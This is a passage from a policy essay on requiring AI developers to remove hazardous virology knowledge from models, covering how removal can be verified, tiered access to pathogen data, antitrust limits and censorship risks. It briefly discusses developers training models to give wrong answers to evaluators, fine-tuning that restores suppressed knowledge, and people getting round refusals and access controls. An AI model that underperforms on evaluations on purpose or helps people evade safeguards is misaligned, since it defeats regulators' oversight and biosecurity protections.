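A regulator enforcing removal couldn't rely on questioning the finished assistant, because it might refuse to answer whether or not the knowledge had been removed. The European code partly solves this. Developers who sign it must generally give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, such as one never trained to refuse. If that version does well in ordinary biology but fails on hazardous virology, the hazardous knowledge is probably missing.

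A dishonest developer could train even that version to give wrong answers. An evaluator with access to the weights could fine-tune the model on harmless text and test it again. In EleutherAI's experiments, this brought back suppressed knowledge but not knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data. The evaluator could then train the model on relevant papers to measure how much training it takes to restore the knowledge. Anyone can run these tests on an open-weight model without the developer's permission, so compliance is easier to check for open-weight models, which are also the hardest to recall.

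Records of the filtering would provide further evidence. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that European law requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, but a summary of sources wouldn't show which papers had been left out. An inspector would need the filter itself, its threshold and a sample of what it removed. The EU has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This could help expose a company that skipped a promised filter, since some of its engineers would almost certainly know.

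The bigger obstacles are staff and standards. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (GovAI, October 2026) found that companies test for biological risk in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. The tests also cover trusted-access versions less consistently, although those versions are the most likely to contain the removed knowledge. And nobody has set a standard for how little a model must know to count as ignorant. EleutherAI's weakly filtered model still did somewhat better than guessing on one test, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was ignorant enough.

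### Controlling the data before anyone trains on it

Governments could instead restrict who receives the most dangerous data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels. Level 0, the vast majority of biological data, would remain unrestricted. Level 1 includes the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants. Level 4 includes measurements showing which changes make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

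Scientists who wanted level 1 data would use a managed service that logged their access. For levels 3 and 4, they would need approval and would run their code in a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data. No one could take away the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, and would lift restrictions on a pathogen during an outbreak. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

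Restricting access to the data would change the two-company game more thoroughly than a fine. If neither company can get the data, neither has to pay for a filter, and neither can win the other's customers by leaving the data in. Open-weight developers would be in the same position, and attackers couldn't use the data to fine-tune their models. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest this might make some open releases safer. Enforcement would also be easier, because a regulator could check access logs to see who received the data instead of testing models for the knowledge.

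Developers now have to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told Axios that there was no expert guidance on which data was risky (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Few developers seem to try to leave any out. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI review of about 370 biological models, in which fewer than 3 per cent of the accompanying publications described any safeguard.

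The proposal covers only newly created data, so the viral genomes already in public databases would stay there. It also assumes that models need laboratory measurements to learn the most dangerous skills, although Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will spread or survive. Other countries would have to join, because a laboratory abroad could publish similar measurements for anyone to download.

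Pannu's main concern was specialised biological models rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. General assistants learn virology mostly from papers and textbooks, which the proposal would leave in circulation. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act also targets biological models. It would create an advisory group to monitor them and raise an alert about any that seemed dangerous.

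### Buyers who could ask for it

No government or large company is publicly known to require that the models it buys lack hazardous knowledge. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend making federal contracts, grants and computing credits depend on meeting basic biological safety standards, partly because this would need no new law. SecureBio wants independent biological testing of every model the government buys. Either condition would probably favour classifiers as much as filtering, unless the government specified one of them.

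A contract with a 30 per cent profit margin would have to bring in $300 million over the same period as the other figures to close the $90 million gap. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A single contract of that size would not close the gap, but a condition covering all federal purchases might.

However, governments run biodefence laboratories, so they have some of the strongest reasons of any customer to want the full model. A purchasing condition would therefore have to apply to the version a company sells to the public, even when the agency bought the full one. It would have no effect on an open-weight developer that doesn't sell to governments. A government could reach such developers indirectly by requiring researchers with public grants to use only certified models. American rules on synthetic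 DNA restrict those researchers' choice of suppliers in a similar way. But many of the researchers need the missing knowledge.

### Agreements between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the obvious place to negotiate an agreement. It publishes advice on safety practices and helps its members share information about threats. Also in 2023, 15 companies endorsed White House commitments on testing and security. Neither the forum nor these commitments require a company to keep a subject out of its models. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that the forum could run a joint trusted-access programme for biology, which would make removal cheaper by spreading the cost of vetting.

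AI developers that agreed to remove the same subject from their models could break competition law, because competitors would be agreeing to withhold something customers want. American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1986 it ruled against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and said they were protecting patients. Courts treat technical standards more leniently, so they wouldn't necessarily strike down an agreement on filtering, but company lawyers would have good reason to worry.

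European law leaves more room for agreements between competitors. In 2000 the Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, although this reduced choice and the companies held nearly the whole market. It accepted that the environmental benefits and lower electricity bills outweighed the loss. Those buyers shared in the benefit, though, whereas a virologist would get little from a filtered assistant. The Commission also punishes agreements that limit quality. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum.

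Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by publishing a shared standard that each is free to ignore, but that freedom also makes it easier to defect. An American president could offer firmer protection under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits.

An agreement doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it, and signing may change little. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was one of 16 companies that made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Two years later, its GLM-5.2 model refused none of the dual-use biology requests in SaferAI's test.

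### The same filter in a censor's hands

A government could use these methods to remove political history as easily as virology. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that the techniques for making models safe are dual-use. They cite reports that Chinese companies filter their training data using lists of politically sensitive keywords, much as EleutherAI used a list of biological terms. Western models trained on Chinese text shaped by censors also show some of the same omissions when questioned in Simplified Chinese.

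Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop. They acknowledge that a censor has other tools, such as banning foreign models, and they rate filtering as the most expensive of the three kinds of control they compare. China's regulator also relies heavily on refusals, which it can require without waiting for safety researchers to improve filtering. It reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

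This is a good defence of a company that filters by choice, but a weaker defence of a law that requires filtering. A mandate would let a public body decide what models may not know, and a later government could lengthen the list. In July 2025 President Trump used the federal government's purchasing power in a related way, ordering agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

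Missing knowledge is also a more effective form of censorship than refusal, because users can see a refusal and may get round it with a jailbreak, but they get no warning of a gap in the training data and no jailbreak can fill it. Ball and Hackemann note that some people would defend such jailbreaks as insurance for free speech.

Proposed remedies for censorship in AI models include independent audits, public tests for suppressed information, and competition between models. Competition makes it harder to make removal pay, because the freedom to switch that protects people from a censored model also lets a virologist leave a company that filters. Any law strict enough to stop customers from finding an unfiltered model could enforce a ban on political subjects just as effectively.

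A legislature could reduce the danger by defining the subject narrowly in the law, requiring a new vote for any addition, and letting outside auditors examine what the filter removed. American courts might also impose limits. Ball and Hackemann think the Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering censorship. A rule that made developers delete published science could face the kind of free-speech challenge that the encryption controls did.

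### Small developers and useful science

A filtering mandate could also favour large companies, because much of the cost is fixed. If staff and trial runs cost $12 million, that is 0.12 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 12 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The usual answer is to exempt small developers. *AI Act Documents*, a collection of material on the European law, includes a note in which the code's drafters said they expected only 5 to 15 companies to face the systemic-risk rules. But an exempt company that published a capable open-weight model could undo much of what the mandate achieved. A better approach would be to set the threshold by what a model can do and give small developers a ready-made filter. A government would have to control who received the filter, since an attacker could use it to find the documents it was built to remove.

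The scientific objection is harder to answer. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that nobody can identify in advance which data points would teach a biological model to make a virus more virulent but would not also help it check that a viral vaccine is safe. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, and their models would lose useful predictions along with dangerous ones.

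Bloomfield and colleagues would meet this objection by giving qualified scientists controlled access to the data instead of deleting it. That would preserve much of the science but cause delays. They note that committees controlling access to human genetic data in the United States can take months to decide. People also get round access controls. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said that state-linked researchers routinely got round its access controls. A government that required removal would have to accept either some lost research or some risk that the full version reached a laboratory that would misuse it.
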